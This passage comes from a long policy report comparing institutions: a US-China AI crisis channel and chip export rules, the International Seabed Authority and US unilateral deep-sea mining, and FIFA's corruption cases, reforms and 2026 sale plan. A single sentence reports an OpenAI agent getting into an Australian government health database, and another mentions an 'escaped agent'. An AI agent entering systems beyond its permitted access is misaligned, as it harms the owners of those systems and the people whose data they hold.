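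The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting something could argue that an ordinary AI agent doesn't qualify, though the difference in wording may be only a matter of taste.

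The missing definition matters more. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. If an American agent did the same in China, the Chinese government might take it for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But neither text obliges the American government to call.

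The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen and the chip rule

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and the second is that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow a drone to choose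 its own targets in a small engagement. AsiaOne reported no means of checking compliance with either.

Even the narrower version covers more than the previous understanding between the two countries, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

At the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

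States continued to compete over AI throughout this period. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 16 November. American rules already limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, and the best they could get under licence was the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. But they could rent time on better chips in a data centre in another country without importing anything. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

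The rule could have a large effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such data centres.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the restrictions as a new source of friction at an otherwise warm meeting. Bessent saw no contradiction, arguing that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

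### Why the rivals could agree on a channel

Bessent's remark explains much of it. The channel and the military understanding leave both countries free to build the most powerful models they can. In Gan's example, each of two countries gets 1.0 when both race and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. Suppose a hotline prevents some accidents from turning into wars and lowers that chance to 35 per cent. Each country then gets 0.65 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.15. Both are better off without having to slow down or trust the other to hold back. The hotline also makes a pause slightly less attractive, because the gain from pausing together falls from 1.5 to 1.35.

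A channel between two governments also reveals little, because each decides what to report and only the other hears it. Bengio's shared reporting system would presumably give many governments details of weaknesses in American models, and Guterres's verification would require some access to the laboratories. Coe and Vaynman's argument about arms inspections applies here, since evidence that a model is safe could also show a rival how it works.

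A two-member body also gives each member more control, because nothing happens unless both agree. In the General Assembly, the United States lost by 117 to 2, and it would probably lose again on stronger proposals. The Soviet Union was similarly outnumbered in 1946, when the majority at the UN usually sided with Washington.

The two countries may also have thought they needed no other country. They have nearly all the leading laboratories, and a warning about an escaped agent has to reach the government whose systems the agent has entered. That argument works for a crisis between the two but is weaker for the wider problem, as shown by the case of Australia, which has no place in the channel.

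American officials may still mean what they say about sovereignty. A government that opposes global bureaucracy but has no interest in winning an AI race would also prefer a hotline to a UN forum, because a hotline gives nobody power. The preference for a hotline alone therefore doesn't show whether competition or principle explains the American position.

### Evidence against the competition explanation

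The timing suggests that rivalry with China does not by itself explain the change in the American position on governing AI internationally. The two countries were already competing over AI in November 2023, and Washington had restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. Yet both signed the Bletchley declaration, and the United States itself then took AI to the General Assembly. The rivalry continued, but the American position changed when Donald Trump took office. Trump calls global governance a form of "coercion and dominance", according to Nonzero, and his officials apply the idea to AI.

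General hostility to the UN is another possible explanation. On the day in August 2025 when the Assembly created the AI panel by consensus, the United States also forced a vote on a routine text that did not concern frontier technology. The text was about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The United States called it a "pro forma exercise" and lost the vote 114 to 1. The Stimson Center's *How to Deal With Trump at UNGA 80* identifies American payments to the UN as the clearest sign of Trump's hostility. The United States is supposed to cover 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget.

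But the administration's record on multilateral bodies is mixed and varies by issue and institution, according to Romero and Patrick's study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* (2026). At the same meeting where the administration opposed the AI panel, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's Joint Inspection Unit. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with allies on some AI threats but still opposed global frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

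The American vote against a panel that only writes reports is also better explained by dislike of the UN, or fear of what the panel might become, than by rivalry. A country that cared only about its lead could have ignored the panel, or supported it and tried to influence its reports. By opposing it, the United States lost some goodwill and protected no American company from any existing rule.

Rivalry more convincingly explains what both American administrations avoided. Neither Biden nor Trump offered to put frontier AI under binding international limits with inspectors, although they disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy. China has not offered this either. All three governments had reason to fear that restraint would help the other side.

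If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier training, with inspections, and the United States still refused to involve the UN, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. It would show that Washington could accept restraint during a race and that its real objection was to the forum. The Shenzhen understanding is not such an agreement, because it has no reported inspections and limits only how armed forces use AI. It would also count against the explanation if the United States lost the lead and still refused to join a universal forum, since a country that is behind usually has more to gain from common limits.

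China's support for the UN needs a similar test. That support has required few concessions so far, because the UN has not asked for access to Chinese laboratories. In November, Guterres requested common methods of verification, which could require such access. If China agreed to them while still trying to catch up, competition alone would not easily explain its decision.

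## The International Seabed Authority and the race to mine the deep sea

Unlike the UN's AI bodies, the International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, has real power over a new industry. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, nobody may mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction without a contract from the Authority. That seabed, known as "the Area", covers about half of the Earth's surface. Parts of it are strewn with nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. No company has mined them commercially yet, but the United States is preparing to license mining without the Authority. The Authority also faces complaints about its conduct.

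### How the Authority works

The 1982 Convention entered into force in 1994. It makes the minerals of the Area the common heritage of humankind, which means that no state may claim them and members must share the benefits fairly. Rich countries objected to parts of this arrangement, so a 1994 agreement changed the finances and voting rules. The Authority now has 172 members, including the EU, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The United States has never joined.

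A company that wants to explore the Area needs a member state to sponsor it. The Legal and Technical Commission, a group of 41 experts, reviews the application and advises the Council of 36 member states, which decides. By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). A contract runs for 15 years and gives its holder the exclusive right to explore for a mineral in one area, but no right to mine it.

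A company that applies for a nodule contract normally has to offer two areas of similar value. The Authority keeps one in reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own future mining company. The Enterprise resembles a small version of the Atomic Development Authority proposed in the Baruch Plan. So far the Enterprise has an interim director and a budget of about $400,000 a year.

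The treaty divides the Council's seats among groups with different interests. Four seats go to large consumers or importers of the metals, and four to the biggest investors in seabed mining. Once the Commission has recommended a contract, the Council can refuse it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of every voting group. *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, from the anti-corruption institute U4, points out that this gives a few states a lot of power. If two of the four big investors support a contract, the other 34 members can't block it. In practice the Council has never voted on a contract, rule or policy. It works by consensus, which lets a determined minority hold up almost any decision.

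### The unfinished mining code

The Authority has rules for exploration but none for commercial mining. It has been drafting a "mining code" since 2014 and has repeatedly missed its deadlines, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). In July 2026 the Council had still not settled how members would share the profits, or whether the code would cover deposits other than nodules. It will return to the subject in March 2027.

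Much of the delay comes from disagreement among the members. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the damage mining would do. Some also want to protect their mines on land. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Assembly, in which all members sit, that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining tax. It cited a consultants' report which concluded that the Authority could not compensate such countries and still have profits to share.

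Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can require the Council to finish the code within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the application, using the Convention and whatever provisional rules it has. The Pacific island state of Nauru, which official documents now call Naoero, invoked this rule in 2021. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company.

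The two years ran out in 2023 without a code. The rule could force the Council to consider an application, but it couldn't make the members agree. Applying was also unattractive for NORI, because without a code it would not know what royalties it would owe or what environmental limits it would face.

### The allegations about the secretariat

Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, led the secretariat for eight years. Critics accused him of siding with the mining companies and improperly sharing information with them (Thaler 2024, *Leticia Carvalho will be the next Secretary General*). In 2024 he sought a third term, with Kiribati sponsoring his nomination. His opponent was Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer who worked for the UN Environment Programme.

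That June, Kiribati's ambassador, Teburoro Tito, tried to persuade Carvalho to withdraw. According to The Japan Times (2024), she said he had offered to make her Lodge's deputy, with the top job to follow after four years, and another person at the meeting supported her account. PINA, a Pacific news service, reported that Tito told the New York Times he had made the offer and Lodge had approved it. Tito denied that it was a quid pro quo and called it "a suggestion". Lodge said he had not been privy to the discussions or party to the alleged proposal.

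The New York Times put other allegations to Lodge, mostly from people it did not name. His answers appear in the International Seabed Authority's *Responses on behalf of Mr Michel W. Lodge, Secretary-General* (2024).

| Allegation | Reply |
|---|---|
| He was too close to contractors and to states that wanted mining soon | Regular contact with them was a proper part of the job |
| He used official trips to campaign | All travel was on official business, planned months ahead |
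| He told African delegates that a senior post could go to their group | No comment on hearsay; the Authority fills posts by open competition |
| Interested parties offered to pay the overdue contributions of some members so that they could vote | No comment on hearsay |
| Others offered to pay delegates' travel costs | The secretariat knew of no such offers, and Lodge condemned the practice |

The allegation about overdue contributions is unproven, but such a scheme would have been cheap. Members that fall two years behind can lose their vote, and the smallest annual contribution in 2024 was $831, according to *Fight over seabed agency leadership turns nasty* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Restoring a vote could have cost less than $2,000. Each member has one vote in the election, as at FIFA. In July 2026, 49 members were at least two years behind.

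Carvalho beat Lodge by 79 votes to 34 on 2 August 2024, according to Mongabay's *Brazil’s Carvalho to lead ISA following predecessor’s controversial term* (2024). The vote removed Lodge, but it was not a finding of misconduct, since delegates may have wanted a scientist or a slower approach to mining. Carvalho promised to investigate Lodge's dealings, E&E News reported in *Seabed mining leader vows to investigate predecessor*. U4 did not try to judge the allegations, but it later reported that nobody appeared to have investigated them independently and that no mechanism existed for doing so.

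Lodge pointed out that outside auditors had never reported fraud or improper spending. That is some evidence that the accounts were sound, but an audit of payments would be unlikely to reveal a job offer made in conversation. A Kingston accounting firm audited the 2025 accounts and found that the Authority had kept proper records, according to the International Seabed Authority's *ISA Financial Statements 2025* (2026). In July 2026 the Assembly asked the secretariat to look into using the UN's auditors instead, and Carvalho said she supported closer alignment with UN standards.

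Her own secretariat has also drawn complaints. The finance committee thought the secretariat might have broken the limit on moving money between parts of the budget. Members asked for an explanation of 19 legal cases involving former staff. They are also drafting a policy to protect whistleblowers, more than thirty years after the Authority was founded.

U4's account of overlapping roles is better supported than the allegations about the election. In 2022 the president of the Council also headed a contractor. In 2025 nine countries sat on all of the Authority's main bodies while holding or sponsoring contracts that those bodies supervised. State-owned organisations hold most of the contracts directly, so a government may help write the rules, hold a contract under them and then judge whether it has complied. The Commission meets in private, and the Authority does not publish its contracts.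 These arrangements would make favouritism hard to detect, but they do not prove that anyone acted corruptly.

The Authority also has a financial reason to want mining. Its members' contributions now fund it, but the treaty's drafters expected mining revenue to replace those contributions. Members that want to stop paying have the same incentive.

### The American route

In late March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to the US government for permission to mine. A 1980 law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up licensing. The subsidiary then applied for many of the areas that its sister companies were exploring under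 contracts with the Authority.

A company needs an exploration licence and then a commercial recovery permit, and NOAA now allows it to apply for both together. The applications had advanced a long way by December 2026:

- In August NOAA published a combined application, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026).
- By the end of September NOAA had certified one of the firm's exploration applications. Conservation groups sued, complaining that the agency had withheld the relevant documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).
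- On 9 November the firm said it expected a decision on a licence and a permit by mid-December, as Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported.
- On 4 December Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) of Vancouver announced that NOAA had found its exploration application complete, which is an earlier step than certification.

The Metals Company's applications were still pending in early December. The exploration leases that the United States awarded in November are separate, because they cover American federal waters (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

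### A company on both sides

The Metals Company kept its contracts with the Authority while it pursued the American ones. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. NORI called the decision unlawful, and in June 2026 it took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. This case and a parallel one by a Tongan subsidiary were the Chamber's first contentious cases, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

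On 18 July the judges declined NORI's request to suspend the inquiry, but unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its questions and give NORI a reasonable time to answer, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). The Chamber is a stronger check than most international organisations face. Contractors and member states can sue the Authority there, but islanders and conservation groups can't, and the Chamber may not rule on how the Authority uses its discretion.

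Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years. The Commission had recommended the extension, and many delegations said it should not affect the inquiry. Greenpeace called the extension a "dangerous precedent" and objected that data NORI had gathered under its contract with the Authority then supported the American application.

The extension shows how weak the Authority's position is. It could in principle punish NORI by ending its contract, but a firm with an American permit for the same area would have less to lose. The inquiry might deter other contractors more, if they cannot get a permit from another government.

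### How other governments responded

Carvalho said in March 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law. France and many other members agree. The United States answers that the Convention's mining rules bind only the states that accepted them, and that all states' freedom to use the high seas predates the treaty. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law obliges the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage beforehand, whichever side is right about mining rights. Mining stirs up clouds of sediment that can drift out of the licensed area.

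China wants members to finish the mining code and supports asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion. It suggested asking whether a state outside the Convention breaks international law by acting alone in the Area, and what the Authority could do about it. Russia also supported asking for an opinion and urged the United States to join the Convention. African states complained that applications made outside the Convention cover about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for the Enterprise.

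Members could not agree on the request in July 2026. Australia said members had not yet considered whether an opinion was necessary, and Britain worried that seeking one would take time from other work. They will return to the request in 2027, but the United States may already have issued permits by then.

China has its own interests in defending the Authority. It has given more to two of the Authority's main funds than any other country, according to the Stimson Center (2024), and a Chinese state body received one of the three contract extensions in July. China also has influence at the Authority, where the United States is only an observer. These interests don't make China's legal argument wrong, and states with no contracts make the same argument.

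### Did distrust cause the bypass?

The allegations about Lodge explain very little of the American decision. His critics said he was too friendly to mining companies, which is unlikely to bother a government that wants mining to begin. The Authority's members had also replaced him before Trump signed the order. The United States passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, fourteen years before the Authority existed, so the Authority's conduct can't have been the original reason for creating a separate route to mining.

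The contest over minerals explains more. The order aims to secure American supplies and reduce dependence on rivals. In September 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum presented the coming permits as part of a strategy to expand supply chains for the country and its allies (Gleason, 2026, *US aims to issue deep-sea mining permits within months*). American officials told the Assembly in July that seabed minerals were a national security priority. They also criticised the institution, warning against "excessive delay" and rules that unfairly benefit state-subsidised companies. They combined the same competitive motive with criticism of the institution when rejecting global AI governance.

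The complaint about delay has substance, and the delay probably influenced The Metals Company. Space Daily reported that, before turning to the American government, the firm had hoped to receive the Authority's first mining licence. If members had adopted a mining code in 2023, the firm would probably have applied to the Authority, and the American government would have had one fewer company ready to use its law. But the United States might still have wanted a separate route, since mining under the Authority would have meant sharing the proceeds and following rules on which it had no vote.

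The United States could get a vote by joining the Authority. In July 2026 members elected Italy to one of the four Council seats for large consumers, on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States became a member. In that seat, American diplomats could oppose rules that favoured Chinese state companies, and because the Council adopts the mining code by consensus, they could delay a code they disliked. A government worried mainly about accountability would have good reason to take the seat, but joining would require a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which has never voted on the Convention.

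## FIFA from the 2015 indictments to the 2026 revolt against its president

The Seabed Authority's members voted Michael Lodge out. FIFA's president faces a similar election, in which each of the 211 national football associations has one vote, so 106 votes make a majority. But the president's administration distributes hundreds of millions of dollars a year in development money, much of it to those associations. Since 2015, prosecutors, reformers and rival football officials have tried to restrain FIFA's leaders. The most effective restraint in 2026 was a threat by European teams to stop playing.

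### What a vote costs

FIFA earns most of its money from the men's World Cup. *FIFA plans* (Ford and Penfold, 2026) reports that Gianni Infantino, FIFA's president since 2016, has put revenue for the latest four-year cycle at $15 billion. FIFA returns part of this to its member associations through the FIFA Forward programme, which it values at $8 million per association for 2023 to 2026 (FIFA, 2026).

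That comes to about $1.7 billion for all 211 associations, or 11 per cent of revenue. The 106 associations that could decide an election together receive $848 million, or under 6 per cent of revenue.

The same payment is worth far more to small voting associations than to large ones. For Montserrat, a FIFA member and Caribbean island with about 4,400 residents, $8 million is roughly $1,800 per resident, while for Germany, whose association also has large sponsors, it is about ten cents. A president who added $1 million to every association's payment would spend 1.4 per cent of FIFA's revenue. The increase would make little difference to Germany, but a small association could use it to hire coaches and build a pitch.

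There is a good case for this arrangement. A few rich countries generate most of football's income, and equal payments spread it to places that would otherwise have very little. Equal payments also work poorly as bribes, because an association receives the money however it votes.

The president can still gain votes from it in two ways. He can take credit for raising the total, as Infantino did in his 2016 campaign, when he promised each association $5 million over four years and told the delegates that FIFA's money was their money. His administration can also grant favours unequally, such as approval for a building project, a committee seat or help in a dispute. An association that depends on FIFA may support the president to stay on good terms with the people who process its applications. None of this has to break a rule, so patronage is harder to prosecute than bribery.

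### The American prosecutions

On 27 May 2015 Swiss police arrested seven football officials in Zurich at the request of the United States. Prosecutors in Brooklyn had charged nine officials and five businessmen with racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering, among other offences. They alleged more than $150 million in bribes and kickbacks over 24 years. In December they charged 16 more officials and raised the alleged total to over $200 million.

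Most of the schemes involved media rights. A regional confederation owns the television and marketing rights to its tournaments and usually sells them to a marketing company, which resells them to broadcasters and sponsors. Suppose a set of rights is worth $100 million. In an open auction, companies would bid close to that. If one company instead bribes the confederation's officials with $10 million to sell it the rights privately for $70 million, the company makes $20 million, the officials make $10 million and the confederation loses $30 million. Prosecutors alleged that in the largest scheme, three companies agreed to pay $110 million in bribes for the rights to several editions of the Copa América, South America's main tournament for national teams. They had paid about $40 million before the arrests.

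Other charges concerned votes on where to hold the World Cup. Prosecutors alleged that Jack Warner, who ran CONCACAF, the North American, Central American and Caribbean confederation, received $10 million in return for supporting South Africa's bid for 2010. South African officials admitted the payment but said it was meant for football in the Caribbean. Chuck Blazer, who had been Warner's deputy, became an informant in 2011 and pleaded guilty in 2013. He told the judge that he and other members of FIFA's executive committee had agreed to take bribes over the choice of South Africa. In 2020 prosecutors also alleged that officials had taken bribes to vote for Russia as host in 2018 and Qatar in 2022, which both countries denied.

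More than two dozen people pleaded guilty. In December 2017 a jury convicted Juan Ángel Napout, a former head of the South American confederation, and José Maria Marin, a former head of Brazil's federation. It acquitted Manuel Burga of Peru. Napout received nine years in prison and Marin four, and an appeals court upheld both convictions in 2020.

Prosecutors have had less success in a later case. In March 2023 a jury convicted Hernán López, a former Fox television executive, and Full Play, an Argentine marketing company. The trial judge threw out both verdicts that September because the Supreme Court had just narrowed the law on fraud. The defendants had been convicted of depriving football bodies of their officials' honest service, and the judge doubted that the law covered the bribery of a foreign private employee. An appeals court reinstated the verdicts in July 2025. But in December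 2025 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that it wanted the case dismissed.

That request did not cover the earlier guilty pleas and jury verdicts, but it shows a weakness of this kind of external enforcement, which depended heavily on what one government chose to pursue. American prosecutors could act because FIFA's officials had no immunity and much of the money had passed through American banks. No other country had brought a comparable case against football's leaders.

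The prosecutors also treated FIFA as a victim of its own officials. In 2021 the Justice Department agreed to give FIFA and two confederations up to $201 million in recovered money. This was legally sound, because the bribes had cost the confederations income, but it meant that the cases punished individuals and left FIFA in charge of its own structure.

FIFA's members showed little wish to punish anyone. Two days after the arrests, they re-elected Sepp Blatter, who had been president since 1998. He led the first round by 133 votes to 73, just short of the two-thirds he needed to win outright, and his opponent then withdrew. Blatter announced his resignation four days later, as outside pressure grew.

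### The Swiss cases

The Swiss case against Blatter concerned 2 million Swiss francs that FIFA paid in 2011 to Michel Platini, who then ran UEFA, the European confederation. Both men called it late payment for advisory work Platini had done between 1998 and 2002. FIFA's ethics committee rejected their account and banned them both for eight years in December 2015. Appeals later shortened the bans, but Platini, who had been a favourite to succeed Blatter, could not stand for president.

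Swiss prosecutors charged both men with fraud in 2021. A court acquitted them in July 2022, an appeals court acquitted them again in March 2025, and the prosecutors decided not to appeal further. Unlike the courts, the ethics committee did not need proof of a crime, since a federation can ban an official for a conflict of interest or a badly documented payment. Still, the case helped to decide who would lead world football, even though it never produced a conviction.

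Infantino also came under investigation in 2020, when a special prosecutor opened proceedings over his unrecorded meetings with the Swiss attorney general, whose office was investigating football at the time. Infantino denied wrongdoing, and the investigators closed the case in 2023 without charges.

### The 2016 reforms and the dismissals of 2017

In February 2016, at the meeting that elected Infantino, the associations approved a package of reforms:

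- The president and the members of FIFA's governing body could serve no more than three terms of four years.
- A council of 37, mostly elected through the six confederations, replaced the old executive committee. It would set strategy, while a secretary general and professional staff would run the business.
- Candidates for senior posts would have to pass integrity checks.
- Independent people would chair the committees on ethics, audit and governance.
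- FIFA would publish what it paid its leaders.

Some of this worked. FIFA's financial report now gives the president's pay, which FIFA still refused to disclose at the time of Pielke's 2013 study. FIFA also moved the choice of World Cup hosts from the executive committee to the full congress, so a bidder can no longer win by buying a dozen votes.

The committees kept their independence for a much shorter time. In May 2016 the congress gave the new council temporary power to appoint and dismiss committee members. Domenico Scala, who chaired the audit committee and had helped design the reforms, resigned in protest. A year later the council replaced both heads of the ethics committee, Cornel Borbély and Hans-Joachim Eckert, who said hundreds of cases were still open.

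It also replaced Miguel Maduro, the Portuguese lawyer who chaired the governance committee. Two months earlier, his committee had barred Vitaly Mutko, Russia's deputy prime minister, from standing again for the council, reasoning that a serving politician could not be neutral. Maduro later told British MPs that FIFA's leadership had pressed him to let Mutko stand. FIFA defended the changes as a way to bring in people from more regions, and called its contacts with Maduro's committee normal.

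The council could legitimately choose new people when the old terms ended. But because the council makes that choice, a committee chair who wants another term has a reason to avoid offending it or the president, who leads it.

In 2022 the council also loosened the term limit slightly by deciding that Infantino's first term, which lasted only three years because he was completing Blatter's, did not count. He can therefore serve until 2031, fifteen years after he took office.

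### Why the rules did not bind the leaders

*(Mis)governing world football?* (Brett and Tomlinson, 2025) concludes that the reforms strengthened the rules by which others can hold FIFA to account. But it argues that the leadership can still "capture" FIFA's democratic processes, exploit its monopoly over lucrative contracts and evade regulation.

FIFA's monopoly removes the usual penalty for bad management. A broadcaster that dislikes how FIFA behaves cannot buy another World Cup, so it keeps paying, and the president still has money to distribute to the members who could vote him out. Infantino faced no opponent in 2019 or 2023, perhaps because the members were content or because potential challengers thought they could not win.

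The prosecutions didn't change this arrangement either. Pielke wrote in 2022, after the American convictions, that FIFA was carrying on "largely unaccountable". Tomlinson argued in an interview with Transforming Society before the 2026 World Cup that FIFA's accountability and transparency had not kept up with its power.

FIFA sees the decade differently. According to FIFA, Infantino thanked the associations in February 2026 for following a path of "reform, transparency and development". His supporters can also cite the $4.6 billion that the Forward programme has given to associations and confederations since he took office (Gallagher, 2026, *FIFA receives three presidential bids as Infantino faces challengers*). FIFA credits the programme with helping Cabo Verde and Curaçao reach their first World Cup in 2026.

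This is an achievement if associations spent the money well, and a president who delivers it deserves some votes. But it doesn't answer Brett and Tomlinson's complaint, which is about who can stop the president. A popular leader with growing revenue rarely tests that, but Infantino did in July 2026.

### The plan for a $20 billion company

On 28 July 2026, nine days after the World Cup final, The Times and the Financial Times reported that Infantino wanted to sell part of FIFA's commercial business to private investors. FIFA said that afternoon that a new subsidiary, FIFA Forward Enterprise, would take over broadcasting, sponsorship, ticketing and operations for the World Cup and other tournaments. FIFA valued the subsidiary at $20 billion and planned to raise up to $4.2 billion by selling a minority stake, reported as 20 per cent.

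FIFA would keep a majority on the company's board and sole authority over the rules, the calendar and the competitions. Thrive Eternal would lead the investors. It belongs to a group founded by Joshua Kushner, whose brother Jared is President Trump's son-in-law.

The associations would have done very well:

| | 2023–2026 | 2027–2030 under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Forward money per association | $8 million | $20 million |
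| Optional one-off payment | None | Up to $20 million |
| Most an association could receive | $8 million | $40 million |
| Total for all 211 | $1.7 billion | Up to $8.4 billion |

Paying $20 million to each of 211 associations would cost $4.22 billion, almost exactly what FIFA meant to raise. In effect, FIFA would have sold a permanent share of its business and offered the proceeds to the associations that elect its president. It planned to raise the money by the end of 2026, before the presidential election due in March 2027. Oman Observer's *FIFA plans $20 billion subsidiary to run World Cup* described the money as a sweetener.

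The rest of the increase was less certain. FIFA said the extra $12 million per association in Forward money would come from additional revenue the company earned. That required about $2.5 billion over four years on top of the $14 billion FIFA had already budgeted, an increase of 18 per cent, and the investors would also have expected a return.

FIFA's strongest defence was its promise to go ahead only if a majority of member associations agreed and the council approved the necessary rule changes. No association had to take the one-off payment, and those that voted against would still receive the higher Forward money if the plan passed. FIFA added that it often created subsidiaries without asking anyone, and that other sports bodies had set up similar companies.

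Carlos Cordeiro, Infantino's senior adviser and a former partner at Goldman Sachs, thought it was a bad deal. According to Ford and Penfold, he pointed out that FIFA had billions of dollars in reserves and no debt, so it could increase its payments without selling anything. He also asked whether there had been a competitive process and who would benefit. UEFA argued that investors' need for a return would eventually influence the calendar and the format of tournaments, whoever held a board majority.

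Infantino may also have had a personal interest. The Times, citing whistleblowers, reported that he stood to earn about $30 million a year from running the company, according to Insider Sport's *FIFA World Cup sell-off* (2026). His current pay and bonus total just over $6 million. He has repeatedly denied that he would enrich himself through the project.

### Four days of revolt

UEFA opposed the plan within an hour of the first reports. On 30 July its 55 associations voted unanimously to boycott every FIFA competition until FIFA abandoned the plan and gave binding assurances that it would never sell a stake in its competitions. UEFA called the proposed vote "governance by intimidation". The same day CONCACAF and its 41 associations rejected the plan, and the Asian confederation warned that it could not succeed without all six regional blocs, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

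Senior FIFA staff then turned against Infantino. Cordeiro resigned on 31 July and urged senior colleagues to speak out. Hours later Kevin Lamour, FIFA's chief operating officer, called the plan "the project of one person" and said Infantino had deceived the staff, according to ABC7 Chicago's *UEFA declares no confidence in Infantino and vows accountability* (2026). Arsène Wenger, who heads football development at FIFA, later said he had learned of the plan from the media.

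Five directors had known more. The Express Tribune's *UEFA keeps pressure on Infantino* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Infantino's team presented the plan to them in a New York hotel on the eve of the World Cup final, and that two of them, including Lamour, refused to sign off on it. The plan was still announced ten days later. FIFA dismissed Lamour on 17 August.

Infantino withdrew the plan late on 31 July. In the statement FIFA published, he said it had caused divisions that were no longer in the project's interest, "regardless of the level of support".

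The dispute then turned to Infantino's presidency. Prince Ali bin Al Hussein, who heads Jordan's association and has twice run for the FIFA presidency, accused Infantino of "blackmail". He alleged that FIFA had offered to help Jordan recover money it was owed in return for endorsing Infantino's re-election. FIFA declined to comment. Sky News reported that some associations had received letters of endorsement from FIFA with their own president's name and signature already on them. Nobody has tested these reports in a hearing, but if accurate, they are examples of the unequal favours on which patronage depends.

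In a joint letter on 10 August, UEFA, CONCACAF and the Asian confederation accused Infantino of "deception". FIFA had promised to review the affair and report to its own council, but the confederations wanted an independent outsider to run the review, with no role for FIFA's administration. On 15 October Infantino apologised to the council for "mistakes" but did not give the details his critics wanted, according to PBS News' *Infantino apologizes to FIFA Council for World Cup furor* (2026).

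UEFA is also preparing a criminal complaint in Switzerland alleging "criminal mismanagement", which applies when people who manage someone else's assets breach their duties and cause a loss. UEFA may struggle to show a loss because FIFA never sold the stake, though FIFA may have spent money on advisers. UEFA has asked American courts to order the bank JPMorgan, Kushner's firm and others to hand over documents. FIFA responded by accusing UEFA of making false statements and trying to influence the election (Brown, 2026, *FIFA challenges UEFA in court as Infantino reviews $2.1bn funding plan*). By mid-November a New York judge had refused to let two FIFA subsidiaries join the case there but had not ruled on UEFA's request, according to Gallagher.

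On the evidence so far, the plan was a failure of governance, because Infantino brought a sale of this size close to a vote before most of the people responsible for overseeing him knew about it. Unlike the media-rights schemes, it is not a proven case of corruption, since no court or ethics committee has found that he or anyone else committed an offence over it.

### What stopped the plan

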